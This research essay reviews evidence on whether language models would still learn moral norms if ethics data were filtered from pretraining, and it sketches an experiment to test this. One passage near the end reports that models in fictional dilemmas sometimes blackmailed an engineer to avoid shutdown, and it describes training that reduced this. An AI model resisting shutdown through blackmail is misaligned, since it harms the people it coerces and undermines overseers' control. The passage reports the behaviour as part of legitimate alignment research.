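Better evidence comes from testing the probe on a kind of pair it wasn't trained on. The harder set has four kinds, in which the moral difference depends on a person's motive, the target of an act, its consequences or the roles of the people involved. Reblitz-Richardson trained the probe on three kinds and tested it on the fourth, which shared almost none of the decisive words with the other three. On the finished model, the probe's accuracy was 85%, against 60% for the word counter. In the early checkpoints, accuracy on this test rose from 55% before training to 78% at step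 5,000 and about 82% by step 9,000. So after training on about 10 billion tokens, the model represented something about whether an act was good or bad in its context.

Even in an unfiltered model, a large gap between when different moral concerns appear would be evidence for or against the prediction. Probes for all six concerns reached perfect accuracy in their best layer by step 3,000. At step 1,000, the probe for authority was already perfect and the one for care was not. But each test had only 16 sentences and the two results differed by only two sentences, so the study rightly draws no conclusion about the order.

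### Fables, maxims and Darwin

The same study includes an experiment that resembles a test of whether models need moral text. Reblitz-Richardson further trained three copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000. The first was trained on fables and fairy tales by Aesop, the Brothers Grimm and Andersen, the second on hundreds of thousands of tokens of bare moral statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and the third on writing by Darwin as a non-moral comparison.

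| Further training text | Size in tokens | Peak probe accuracy | Average noise tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fables and fairy tales | 247,000 | 0.740 | 7.38 |
| Repeated moral statements | 500,000 | 0.750 | 5.63 |
| Darwin | 420,000 | 0.750 | 6.94 |

The probes were about equally accurate on all three copies but differed in robustness, which the study measured by adding random noise to the activations until a probe's accuracy fell below 60%. Probes on the copy trained on moral statements tolerated the least noise. Reblitz-Richardson attributes this to the copy memorising the repeated sentence patterns, which left distinctions that a small disturbance could blur. But the activations in that copy were also weaker overall, so the same noise disturbed them more. Correcting for this removed about two thirds of the gap, and the rest was only just statistically distinguishable from zero.

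Darwin worked as well as Aesop, but this doesn't show that moral text is unnecessary, because all three copies had already been trained on about 2 billion tokens of general text, with whatever moral content it contained. The extra training exposed each copy to only about 2 million tokens, counting repeats, or roughly a thousandth as much. That is probably too little to erase what the model had already learned about morality or to add much to it. Accuracy was already at its peak of about 80% when the extra training began, and none of the three texts improved it.

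The comparison therefore measures how a small amount of additional text affects a model that can already tell moral words from neutral ones. To measure what moral text contributes, a researcher would have to remove it before pretraining, as filtered-corpus experiments have done for other subjects.

### Whether "moral" circuits are moral

*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* examined seven base models and their post-trained versions to test whether a part that changes a model's moral answers can accurately be called a moral circuit.

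The study focuses on attention heads, the components that carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. To test a head, the researchers gave a model a phrase such as "Mocking a crying child at the playground is morally" and looked at the probabilities of approving and disapproving next words. They then repeated the run, replacing that head's output with its output from a run on "Comforting a crying child at the playground is morally". If the verdict moved towards approval, the head had helped to produce the verdict. In each model, they selected the ten heads that stood out most on moral phrases compared with neutral ones.

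They then tested these heads on 227 new pairs of phrases. Some pairs were moral, and others involved standards such as prudence (inspecting a tent before a camping trip versus forgetting to) and politeness (greeting the host of a party versus avoiding him). Five annotators who didn't know the intended categories had checked every pair, so people did see the "non-moral" pairs as non-moral.

Removing the output of the ten heads discussed earlier reduced the models' preference for the better option by between a fifth and a quarter, in both moral and non-moral judgments. When the word "morally" was left out, the heads had just as large an effect on phrases in which something good or bad merely happened to a person. Post-training did little to change each head's share of the effect.

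The researchers also examined features, the simpler components that a separate program can break a model's activations into. Many of the features that had seemed moral were responding to the word "morally". In one model, their average activity on moral phrases fell from 0.150 to 0.007 when the last word became "typically". On neutral phrases, it rose from 0.001 to 0.096 when the last word became "morally".

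Models still seem able to tell morality from manners. When the researchers gave examples and then asked what a phrase was "a matter of", every model favoured the same standard as the annotators between 81% and 92% of the time. The models seem to represent which standard applies, but to reach the verdict mostly through a general process of evaluation.

To show that a circuit is specifically moral, researchers therefore need to compare moral norms with other kinds of norm, but many earlier studies compared moral sentences only with neutral ones. The components they found may well affect moral answers without being specific to morality.

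If the machinery for judging is general, a model trained without ethics data could still learn much of it from restaurant reviews, safety manuals and complaints about bad workmanship, which an ethics filter would probably leave in. It might lack only the information about which acts are morally wrong. This is speculation, since all 14 models had gone through ordinary pretraining. If it is right, high overall retention would be less surprising.

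### Getting moral verdicts from a base model

Base models are poor at answering moral questions directly. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei reported that Llama-3.1-8B did barely better than chance when asked whether simple moral claims were true. They suspected that the model had the relevant information but didn't use it to answer.

Internal Coherence Maximization starts by labelling a few claims "true" or "false" at random, then repeatedly proposes labels for other claims and revises old ones. It favours a set of labels if the model can predict each label well from all the others, and it penalises contradictions. Nobody supplies correct answers. If the final labels still match human judgments, the distinction between right and wrong must have been one of the patterns the model could predict most easily.

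The researchers applied this method to four base models and about 2,000 claims from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of everyday judgments by paid volunteers. In every model, the labels matched the human ones at least 81% of the time. Chatbot versions of the same models matched them less often when asked directly.

On a second benchmark, ETHICS, accuracy rose more for some types of question than for others. For everyday cases, such as feeding a neighbour's dog expired meat, it rose from 65% to 86% in Llama-3.1-8B and from 67% to 96% in Mistral. For questions about which of two experiences is more pleasant, it rose only from 52% to 60% in Llama and from 49% to 60% in Mistral.

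This is good evidence that ordinary pretraining gives a model a usable distinction between acceptable and unacceptable conduct, but it gives no reason to think the distinction came from anything other than moral text. Some of the everyday cases in ETHICS came from a Reddit forum where people describe what they did and strangers decide whether they were in the wrong. Models trained on web text may have been exposed to thousands of such verdicts. The method needs a concept that is already salient to the model, and a large supply of these verdicts would help make this one salient.

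The third test in the paper shows how easily a benchmark can mix up norms and facts. The questions were about whether people in various groups have certain rights, such as the right to own property, and a "no" counted as a moral error. The error rate was about 12% for base models and about 4% with the new method. But a "no" may be an accurate description of the world. When the researchers changed the wording to say that people *should* have the right, errors fell sharply for all the models.

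### Tracing answers to the training text

*One Model, Many Morals* tested whether OLMo-2-32B, whose training data is public, repeats moral verdicts from that data word for word. If it did, removing the documents that contain those verdicts would remove the verdicts from its answers. The researchers searched the data for phrases from more than 26,000 English answers to moral questions. Nearly all the matching documents came from the pretraining data.

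Only about 3.1% of the words and word pieces in the answers were in passages that matched the training text exactly. These matches appeared mostly in the middle of the model's reasoning rather than in its final decision, and correct answers contained about as many as incorrect ones. The researchers conclude that the model was generalising from many documents rather than reproducing memorised judgments.

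That conclusion is reasonable, but it doesn't mean that the model didn't need those documents. An exact search can't find a paraphrase. A model trained on a thousand differently worded condemnations of theft can produce one that matches none of them, and its verdict may still depend on having seen them. Only retraining the model without the documents would show how much they mattered.

### Telling a model to ignore morality

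In the forum experiment about enslaving a fictional alien species, the experimenter tried an easier way to exclude ethics, using a prompt that told a base version of Qwen not to appeal to any existing moral rules, laws or consensus. The experimenter, who was the only rater, judged that 82% of the 49 coherent answers still opposed the forced labour.

An instruction of this kind does not change what the model was trained on. It may stop the model from citing a commandment or a law, but the training text has already influenced which conclusions the model is likely to reach, including those it presents as reasoning from first principles. In this case, that text presumably included many arguments against slavery.

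Removing ethics data would mean training a model without those arguments. None of the studies above did this, so they show that models learn a good deal of morality without moral post-training, but not that they would learn it without ethics data.

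## Can a model learn a rule that has been cut from its training text?

Linguists have been removing grammatical rules from training text for several years. Grammar is easier to remove than morality because a program can recognise most constructions by their form. The results are still the best available guide to how much a model can recover from indirect evidence.

### How filtered-corpus training works

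In "A sketch of lights doesn't appear", the verb has to agree with "sketch", although "lights" is closer to it. To test whether a model can learn this rule without examples, a researcher uses a parser, a program that labels the grammatical role of each word, to find and delete every sentence in the training text whose subject includes a phrase like "of lights". The researcher trains one model on the full text and an otherwise identical one on the filtered text, then tests both on pairs of sentences that differ only slightly, such as the one above and "A sketch of lights don't appear". A model gets a pair right if it assigns the grammatical sentence the higher probability, so guessing would get half of the pairs right.

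Patil, Jumelet and colleagues (2024) applied this method to 15 constructions in *Filtered Corpus Training (FiCT) Shows that Language Models can Generalize*, using 83 million tokens of Wikipedia. In the example about sketches and lights, the model trained on the full text got 81.3% of the pairs right, and the filtered model got 74.2%. Guessing would get 50% right, so the filtered model kept 24.2 of the full model's 31.3 points above chance, or about 77%. The filter removed 18.5% of all sentences, but it left sentences such as "She bought a sketch of lights", where "of lights" is part of the object, and many simple sentences in which a verb agrees with its subject. A model could combine what it had learned from both kinds.

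Removing a construction generally did little damage. Transformers, the kind of network behind today's chatbots, predicted text better than an older kind called LSTMs but handled the missing sentences no better, so a model that predicts text well won't necessarily be good at recovering a missing rule. For one filter, Patil and colleagues could not easily say which of the remaining sentences a model could learn the rule from. That rule allows "An actor arrived at at most six lakes" but not "No actor arrived at at most six lakes".

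The grammar experiments removed one construction at a time and left the rest of English grammar in place. The moral equivalent would be to remove text about returning borrowed things but keep text about theft, debts and broken promises, from which a model could easily infer that borrowed things should be returned. Removing all ethics data would also remove these related norms, so models would probably learn the missing moral norms less well than they learned the missing constructions.

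### When the remaining text is not enough

Many linguists became interested in such experiments because of the "poverty of the stimulus" argument about how children learn language. The sentences a child hears are compatible with many different rules, yet children reliably learn the right ones. Noam Chomsky and others concluded that children must be born with biases specific to language. The classic example is how English forms questions, as when "The man who can drive will leave" becomes "Will the man who can drive leave?" A child could instead have learned to move the first auxiliary verb to the front, which would produce "Can the man who drive will leave?" By one estimate, sentences that rule out the wrong rule make up less than 0.1% of what adults say to children, but children consistently use the right one by about the age of five.

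Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested the argument on language models in *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*. They removed the decisive sentences for four constructions from training collections of 10 to 50 million words, about as much language as a child encounters by that age. Roughly three quarters of the text was transcribed speech. Even with 10 million words, the transformers did better than chance on all four constructions, though sometimes only slightly.

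| What the model has to know | Accuracy with 10 million words | Accuracy with 50 million words |
|---|---|---|
| "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?", not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" | 68.2% | 72.2% |
| Which auxiliary verb to move in a question | 55.7% | 53.8% |
| "The boy said the girl likes herself", not "himself" | 52.8% | 65.1% |
| "When do you wanna laugh?", not "Who do you wanna laugh?" | 77.7% | 84.9% |

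A shortage of direct examples does not seem to have been the main obstacle. When the researchers put the decisive sentences back at their natural rate, the accuracy of models trained on 50 million words went from 53.8% to 54.1% for questions and fell from 65.1% to 62.1% for "herself" and "himself". They also gave the models biases that might resemble a child's, such as a preference for nearby words that faded during training. These biases improved the models' grammar in general but did not consistently help with the four constructions.

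The results count against the claim that such rules can be learned only with an inborn grammar. They also show that an above-chance score can be weak evidence of learning. A model that condemned the man with the drill in 54% of test pairs might pass a statistical test, but few people would say it had learned the norm.

With much more training text, removing a construction can lower accuracy further, because a model trained on the unfiltered text has learned more from it. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) trained models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, removing one of four constructions at a time. One involved words like "anymore", which most English speakers use in "I'm not playing anymore" but not in "I'm playing anymore". Removing it lowered accuracy on 100 test pairs from 86% to 54% in models trained on 5.6 billion tokens, and from 73% to 46% in models trained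 on 1.3 billion. At both sizes, filtering brought accuracy to chance or below for three of the four constructions, although for one of those three even the unfiltered models never got above 59%. The exception was the contrast between "There are few cars" and "There are all cars", which was easy to learn. The researchers also suspect that their filter missed some examples of it.

These findings conflict less with the earlier ones than they appear to, because Sindlinger and colleagues chose constructions that seemed likely to depend on particular examples, while Patil and colleagues mostly used filters that left closely related constructions in the text. A model evidently still learns a removed rule when similar text remains. Norms about property should be relatively easy to learn this way, since even a corpus without moral judgments would contain many mentions of receipts, locks and requests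 to have things back.

The least encouraging results come from an experiment that added text instead of removing it. For *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?*, Oba, Oseki and colleagues (2024) invented words and inserted sentences containing them into 16 million words of Wikipedia. Suppose the new word is "wug" and the model has to prefer "The wug has devoted herself" to "The wug has devoted himself". The inserted sentence could be the correct answer, a sentence with the same structure ("The wug is painting herself"), or one from which a reader could infer the answer ("The wug judges her work"). The researchers repeated such sentences up to 100 times for each of seven grammatical rules.

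The models learned from sentences identical to the correct answers. For some rules, however, they failed to learn from sentences that had the same structure and differed only in their other words, and sentences with a different structure rarely helped. These were small models, and an invented word is an extreme case because it appears only in the inserted sentences. "Sketch" and "lights" occur in many sentences that no filter would remove.

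A norm about borrowed drills has a similar advantage over a rule against stepping over a particular ceremonial stone, because drills and lending appear in plenty of text unrelated to ethics. Widespread norms tend to concern familiar things, which could make them easier to learn for reasons that have little to do with cooperation.

### Finding the sentences that taught the rule

If a model learns a rule even after examples of it are removed from the training text, it must have learned the rule from some of the remaining sentences. Researchers can look for these sentences with influence functions, which estimate how much each training sentence contributed to a particular answer. Retraining the model once for every sentence would take far too long, so the method compares the changes that training on a sentence makes to the network's connections with the changes that would improve the answer.

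Suppose a network had only two connections, and its answers would improve if the first became stronger by 2 and the second weaker by 1. A sentence that strengthens the first connection by 3 and doesn't change the second scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × 0 = 6. A sentence that only strengthens the second, by 4, scores 2 × 0 + (−1) × 4 = −4, which means it pushes the model away from the right answers. The full formula is qᵀH⁻¹g, where q is the set of changes that would help and g is the set of changes the sentence causes. H corrects for how sensitive the model's predictions are, in general, to each connection. For large networks, researchers can only approximate H.

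Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, ranked about 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences in this way for each of Patil and colleagues' 15 constructions. They set aside the sentences that contained the construction according to its filter, and took the 60,000 most influential of the rest, about 2.5% of the text. Then they trained new models without those sentences. For every construction, accuracy fell further than when they removed 60,000 random sentences of similar length and vocabulary. The extra loss ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12.

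Removing the sentences lowered accuracy on their own construction by a median of 11.4 points and on other constructions by a median of 0.3. The average loss was larger for related constructions (2.2 points) than for unrelated ones (0.4), so learning related rules depends partly on the same text. If norms work the same way, removing the text that supports a norm about debts should also slightly weaken a model's learning of a norm about borrowed tools.

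Some of this "indirect evidence" was direct. One rule was that English has "those horses" but not "that horses". The researchers were supposed to have removed examples of this rule, but their filter removed them only if the noun was on a list taken from the test. "Products" was not on the list, so the sentence "It is not positioned to compete with those products" stayed in the text. It was among the most influential sentences in all five original models.

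Patil and colleagues designed this filter to test whether a model extends a rule from some nouns to others, so the result does not show that a model can learn a rule with no examples in its training text. The filters may also have missed examples they should have caught. Dai and colleagues expect that this was rare, because the filters generally remove too much rather than too little, but they did not check a sample of the influential sentences by hand.

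Researchers also cannot rely on influence functions to find everything a filter missed. Sindlinger and colleagues tested this with sentences they already knew contained a construction, after confirming that models trained without those sentences got the answers wrong. They looked at the ten sentences that the method ranked as most influential for each answer. With the largest model and the best-performing version of the method, up to 86% of the ten contained the construction for "There are few cars", but only 30% did for "himself" and "herself". Many of the other sentences were partly relevant, as "The boy hurt his knee" is to "The boy hurt himself". A simple search for matching words found relevant sentences every time for "himself" and "herself".

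The method did worse with facts, such as Paris being the capital of France. In models trained on Wikipedia, only 19% of the most influential sentences mentioned both parts of the fact, while 66% mentioned just one. The influential text for a moral verdict could be just as unhelpful if it is mostly sentences that happen to mention drills or neighbours.

### The same mistake with a moral norm

Suppose a researcher wants to remove the norm that people should return what they borrow. The filter deletes every passage in which a word such as "borrow", "lend" or "steal" appears near a word such as "wrong", "should" or "shame". But it misses this letter to a local newspaper: "Six months later our ladder is still in his garage, and he has the nerve to wave at us." The letter applies the norm to a ladder, much as the Wikipedia sentence applied the rule about "those" to products. When the filtered model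 then condemns a man who keeps a borrowed drill, the researcher mistakenly concludes that it worked out the norm from ordinary descriptions of social life.

A parser cannot solve this problem, because moral disapproval has no fixed grammatical form. "He has the nerve to wave" expresses it without a moral term, and a sarcastic "What a good neighbour!" does so with a word of praise. A language model that labels passages as moral or not would catch more of these cases than a list of words, but it would still tend to miss those least like what its designers had in mind.

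Patil and colleagues dealt with uncertain cases by deleting too much, which did little harm because Wikipedia has plenty of other sentences about nouns and verbs. Deleting too much is a bigger problem when studying morality. A filter strict enough to remove the letter about the ladder might also remove every account of a lender who asked for a deposit or stopped answering the door. The model is supposed to infer the norm from this indirect evidence. If the researcher removed it as well, we could conclude little from a failure to learn the norm about whether models can infer norms from social life.

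Even with a perfect filter, learning morality would differ from learning grammar in another way. Most published sentences are grammatical, so a model that learns which sentences are likely also learns roughly which are correct. Published stories are full of theft and murder, and hardly anyone writes about people returning borrowed drills on time. A model can therefore learn grammar by imitating its training text, but to learn a norm it has to learn how people react to conduct as well as how they behave.

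### Do children hear enough about right and wrong?

Some philosophers apply the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument to morality. Young children treat hitting someone as a different kind of offence from talking out of turn, and they take some account of whether a person meant to do harm. Parents forbid hitting and talking out of turn in much the same words and seldom explain the difference. The moral nativists Susan Dwyer and John Mikhail argue that what children hear is too sparse and unclear for them to learn such distinctions from experience. They conclude that some moral principles must be innate, as Chomsky concluded about grammar.

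On the nativist view, norms recur across societies partly because all humans start with the same moral principles. A language model starts with none of them, so subtle moral distinctions should be hard for it to learn without ethics data, even if it learns cruder things, such as that people dislike being robbed. Barrett and colleagues found that societies differ in how much intention matters when people judge battery, theft and other wrongs, which is hard for the strongest versions of nativism to explain. But a nativist can reply that culture adjusts the innate moral principles, just as it adjusts innate principles of grammar differently in English and Japanese.

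In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules* (2016), Shaun Nichols and colleagues argued that learners can get surprisingly far with a few examples. They were interested in why many moral rules forbid people to cause a bad outcome but not to let one happen. A child who sees someone get into trouble for causing harm cannot tell from that case alone whether the rule also forbids letting harm happen, since either rule would forbid the act. They argued that the child can work out which rule applies by noticing which cases never come up.

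Suppose a narrow rule forbids 5 kinds of conduct, and a broad rule forbids those 5 and 15 others. If violations of each kind are equally likely to come up, each kind has a probability of 1/5 under the narrow rule and 1/20 under the broad one. One example from the narrow set therefore supports the narrow rule 4 times as strongly as the broad one. Three examples support it 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 times as strongly, because under the broad rule it is unlikely that none of them would come from the other 15 kinds. Psychologists call this the size principle, and they had already used it to explain how children learn that "dalmatian" doesn't mean every dog.

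In one experiment, Nichols and colleagues gave adults a few examples of people breaking an unfamiliar rule, without stating the rule, and asked whether other people had broken it too. When all the examples showed someone bringing about a certain outcome, participants tended to think that a person who merely left such an outcome in place had not broken the rule. When the examples included people who had left it in place, participants tended to infer a broader rule that prohibited this too.

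The experiment supports the reply only in part, because the participants were adults and already knew that many rules forbid acts but not omissions. It shows that people can use this kind of evidence, but not that a child with no moral ideas could start from it.

Applying the reply to language models raises a further problem. The participants knew which cases were violations because the researchers had told them, and children often know because somebody scolds them. In text, such labels are verdicts on conduct, which an ethics filter would remove. A model trained on the remaining text would first have to work out from people's reactions which acts counted as violations before it could infer how far the rule extended. Nichols and colleagues may well be right about children, but that gives little reason to expect the filtered model to succeed.

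### Removing talk about AI

Tice and colleagues ran the experiment closest to a moral version of filtered-corpus training. When they filtered out text about AI systems, bad choices on the main questions fell from 45% to 31%. Their models had 6.9 billion parameters (adjustable connections), about a hundred times as many as the models in Dai and colleagues' study of grammar.

Adding text had a much larger effect than removing it. Tice and colleagues used other language models to write documents in which AI systems faced similar temptations, behaved well and had reasons for rejecting the alternative. When these documents made up about 1% of the training text, with nothing filtered out, bad choices on the main questions fell to 9%. A good result was likely on those questions, because the researchers had written about 2,800 such documents for each one. But they also tested the models on a second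 set of questions for which they had written no documents. On those, the ordinary model made bad choices 40% of the time, the model trained on filtered text 22%, and the model trained with the added documents 6%.

Documents about badly behaved AI systems had a weaker effect, raising the share of bad choices on the main questions from 45% to 51% and making no difference on the second set. After both models had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still made the bad choice 34% of the time on the main questions, compared with 9% for the model whose pretraining included the good examples.

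The filter targeted discussion of AI and menacing non-human characters, such as the computer HAL 9000, so writing about the ethics of human conduct remained. The filtered model chose the acceptable action 69% of the time, when guessing between the two options would have given 50%, although its training text contained very little about AI systems facing such choices. It may well have relied on the remaining writing about human conduct. Text about employees who deceive their employers, for example, could have helped.

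Removing writing about AI would also take away different things from removing ethics data. Much of the writing about AI describes machines that deceive people or resist being switched off, so a model trained without it has fewer bad examples to follow when someone tells it that it is an AI. Ethics data contains condemnation of bad conduct as well as descriptions of it, and removing that condemnation could easily make a model's choices worse.

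Still, the experiment is a reason to worry about small amounts of leftover text. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding good examples only in the last tenth of pretraining. These examples came to about 500 million tokens, roughly a thousandth of all the text. They were far more focused on the test than stray moral remarks would be. But if a thousandth of the text can change a model's choices this much, a filter that missed only a small share of the ethics data might leave enough to teach the most common norms.

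### Which moral text carries over to new situations

Some kinds of moral text seem to teach a model more than others. In 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, reported that in fictional dilemmas, models from several developers sometimes took harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) compared ways of training this behaviour out of older Claude models.

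Training on dilemmas much like those in the test improved the test score, but the improvement didn't carry over to separate checks of the models' behaviour. Training a model to advise people with their own ethical dilemmas worked far better, cutting its misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite unlike being at risk of shutdown. Stories about AI systems behaving well also helped, as did documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why.

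A related experiment suggests why explanation might matter so much. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents discussing a statement of intended behaviour, then on examples of good conduct. Models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which statement the earlier documents had discussed. An example of good conduct, like a sentence a child hears, is compatible with many rules. A man who returns a borrowed drill might be honest, afraid of his neighbour or tired of storing it. If the text gives his reasons, the reader can tell which rule he was following.

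If this also holds for pretraining, a filter that deleted bare verdicts such as "Stealing is wrong" but left advice and explanations would remove the less useful part of the ethics data. The filtered model could then retain many norms simply because the more useful part was still there. However, the Claude models had already been pretrained on a great deal of moral writing, as had the small model that Reblitz-Richardson trained further on fables and Darwin. The advice and the stories may have taught them which familiar norms to apply to themselves, without teaching them any new ones.

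## How could the prediction be tested?

No published experiment appears to have removed moral text from pretraining data and then measured each norm separately. The closest is by Tice and colleagues, who removed text about AI. Researchers could build such a test almost entirely from methods they have already tried on grammar, medicine and writing about AI.

### Four depths of removal

The boundary between ethics data and ordinary description is gradual, so a single filter would need an arbitrary cutoff. Researchers could instead train several models, each with a stricter filter than the last.

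An instruction filter would remove moral philosophy, sermons, advice columns and proverbs. A moral-word filter would also remove sentences that use words such as "wrong", "ought" or "unfair" in a moral sense. A loaded-word filter would also remove words that both describe and judge an act, such as "betray" and "steal". A reaction filter would also remove accounts of blame, thanks, apology and punishment.

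Here is a short story to try them on:

*Ruth lent Tom her drill for the weekend, and he kept it all summer. "What you borrow, you must bring back," the vicar said one Sunday. Ruth thought it was wrong of Tom to keep the drill. She told her sister he had stolen it. When Tom asked for her ladder, she shouted at him and shut the door. In September he brought the drill back. He said he was sorry and gave her a bottle of wine. Ruth put the drill in her shed and bought a padlock.*

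| Filter | What it takes out | What a model could still learn from |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The vicar's rule | Ruth's judgment, the accusation, the quarrel, the apology |
| Moral words | "Ruth thought it was wrong of Tom to keep the drill" | The accusation, the quarrel, the apology |
| Loaded words | "She told her sister he had stolen it" | The quarrel, the apology |
| Reactions | The shouting, the shut door, the apology and the wine | The loan, the return, the padlock |

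After the reaction filter, the story reads: "Ruth lent Tom her drill for the weekend, and he kept it all summer. In September he brought the drill back. Ruth put the drill in her shed and bought a padlock." The padlock is the only sign that anyone minded.

The loaded-word filter gives the best test of the prediction, because it removes the verdicts and leaves the reactions. As Cosmos Institute's *Alignment By Default?* points out, someone who makes an excuse accepts that there is a standard and tries to explain a departure from it. Tom's apology also implies a standard, since he would have nothing to apologise for if he had been free to keep the drill. If a model trained with the loaded-word filter condemned him and one trained with the reaction filter did not, the first model probably learned the norm from passages like his apology. A low score with the reaction filter alone would be weak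 evidence, because that filter removes most of the indirect evidence too.

It is hard to guess which filter would do the most damage. *Assert, don't describe* (2026) examines which linguistic features of documents change a model's reasoning about animal welfare, and its title suggests that plain assertions matter most. But the paper also cites work on Wikipedia edits in which concrete language about companies' commitments influenced models more than evaluative scorecards. The loaded-word filter could also do a lot of damage, because the earliest moral distinctions Reblitz-Richardson could detect with a probe during pretraining involved words like "betrayed".

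Deleting every sentence that contains "stolen" would also delete the facts in it. Researchers could remove single words instead. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) removed medical text from pretraining data by deleting either whole documents or only the medical words and phrases. With whole documents deleted, the largest model predicted medical text about as well as an unfiltered model trained with a thirtieth of the computing power. Deleting only words and phrases reduced that fraction to less than a seven-thousandth.

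They tried two ways of doing this. In one, the model still read the medical words as context but was not trained to predict them. This would not work for ethics, because a model that reads "wrong" can learn what people do after they think something wrong. In the other, they replaced each medical word with the same marker, which hides the word but shows that something is missing. From "It was … of Tom to keep the drill", a model could learn that people tend to pass judgment on unreturned loans, though not whether they approve. Replacing some randomly chosen ordinary words with the same marker would make the gaps less informative.

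### How much ethics data would get through?

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of a 500-billion-token corpus is ethics data and that the filter catches 99% of it.

500 billion × 0.02 = 10 billion tokens of ethics data

10 billion × 0.01 = 100 million tokens that the filter misses

*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (Trhlik, Caines and Buttery, 2026) cites an estimate that a child may have encountered about 100 million words by the age of 13. The filter would miss about 100 million tokens of ethics data, or roughly 75 million words, since a token is usually a little shorter than a word. The "ethics-free" model would therefore be trained on about three quarters as many words about ethics as a 13-year-old has encountered on all subjects. If 1% of that data concerned borrowed or stolen property, and a typical passage ran to 50 tokens, the model would be trained on 20,000 passages on that topic.

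A moral filter may also fail to catch 99% of the ethics data. Rathi and Radford's best classifier for medical words disagreed with their reference labels 11% of the time, and medicine has a far more distinctive vocabulary than morality. If a moral filter missed 11% of the ethics data, 1.1 billion tokens would remain. When Rathi and Radford deliberately added more labelling errors, even a small increase made an accurate filter much less effective. They also note that GPT-2 learned some basic French from an English collection in which writers had occasionally quoted French phrases.

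A stricter filter misses less text about ethics but removes more unrelated text. Rathi and Radford varied the strictness of their filter, removing between 3% and 50% of all tokens. The stricter settings suppressed medical knowledge better but worsened performance on everything else.

A random sample small enough to read would contain too little ethics data to measure the leakage. Under the assumptions above, ethics data would make up about one token in 4,900, so someone who checked 5,000 short passages would expect to find one. Searching for one norm at a time would be more efficient. With a phrase index like the one behind *One Model, Many Morals*, researchers could collect passages in which "borrowed" appears near "drill", "ladder" or "book", and have people label a sample of them. This would still miss passages that contain none of the expected words.

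Researchers could also vary the leakage deliberately by training two more models, one with a billion tokens of ethics data put back and one with a filter strict enough to let through only 10 million. If retention barely changed over this hundredfold range, leakage would be an unlikely explanation for it. The stricter filter is essential because adding ethics data would make no difference if the model had already learned everything it could from the original 100 million tokens.

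### Comparison models

The researchers would need a model trained on the full text and, for each of the four filters, a control model trained after removing the same amount of text at random. Each filter needs its own control because deeper filters remove more text. They would also need to repeat text to bring every corpus up to the same size.

An experiment by Trhlik and colleagues shows how useful such a control can be. To reduce gender bias, they added a gender-swapped copy of every sentence that contained a gendered word, which made the corpus about 59% longer. The model became less biased but learned some features of language more slowly. When they duplicated the same number of random sentences instead, performance dropped just as much, but bias fell only slightly. They could therefore attribute the drop in performance to repetition and most of the reduction in bias to the swapped sentences.

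Random removal also has a weakness, because it removes a little from every topic. A moral filter would remove the most from novels, court reports, religious writing and gossip, so the filtered model might simply know less about people. Rathi and Radford saw a mild version of this when their word-level filter slightly reduced knowledge of biology, which borders on medicine, but had no noticeable effect on other sciences. Law, psychology and fiction border on ethics in the same way.

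Filters can also remove mentions of some groups more than others. *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2026) applied seven common filters to web pages and recorded which named people disappeared. A list of banned words removed 2.3% of the sentences that named Western men and 4.2% of those that named Western women. A filter that kept pages resembling a higher-quality collection removed more of the sentences naming men (44.6%) than women (33.1%). A moral filter might remove most of the text about a society that outsiders discuss mainly in terms of its religion. The model would then do badly on that society's norms for reasons unrelated to how widespread those norms are.

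One remedy is to train another control model after removing an equal amount of non-moral writing about people's lives, such as descriptions of meals, weddings and holidays. Another is to ask every model simple questions about the same stories. If a filtered model cannot work out that Tom has the drill, or that Ruth would like to use it, its failure to condemn him is not evidence that it failed to learn the moral norm.

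### Which norms to test

Researchers would first list norms that recur widely, such as respecting possessions and returning favours. They would then need to compare these with local norms that appear about as often in the training text. A ban on eating one's clan's sacred animal is too rare. Better comparisons would be the duty to tip a waiter or the ban on working on the Sabbath, which English speakers often write about although many societies have no such rule. Reblitz-Richardson found that a model's moral concepts did not group as Moral Foundations Theory predicts. The grouping may instead reflect how people write, which is another reason to match for frequency.

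Revenge is worth including in the test because it recurs widely and much modern moral writing rejects it. Leaked ethics data and ordinary stories support the same view of most other norms, but they may differ on revenge. Sermons and advice columns usually discourage it, while many novels and films present it as satisfying. If removing ethics data made a model's answers more favorable to revenge, leaked sermons would be an unlikely cause.

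Finally, researchers should include conventions that are not moral, such as which hand holds the fork. *Are BabyLMs Deaf to Gricean Maxims?* (2025) already provides part of such a test, covering conventions of conversation such as being polite and giving neither too much information nor too little. If a moral filter lowered scores on these as much as on moral norms, it would have damaged social knowledge in general.

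The test pairs would need careful writing. *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* provides a good example. The two versions in each of its pairs had the same number of tokens and differed in only one to three of them, and moral and non-moral pairs used the same sentence patterns. A pair stayed in the study only if at least four of five annotators picked the intended version as better and saw the intended kind of standard in it. Of the 242 pairs rated, 227 met this requirement. A study of recurrence would need annotators from many more societies, and all its norms would need a similar level of detail.

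### From scores to retention

As in the grammar experiments, retention has to measure performance above chance:

retention = (ablated score − chance) / (full score − chance)

In the drill example at the start, the two models scored 90% and 72%, and dividing the second score by the first gave 80% retention. If chance is 50%, retention is (72 − 50)/(90 − 50) = 22/40, or 55%.

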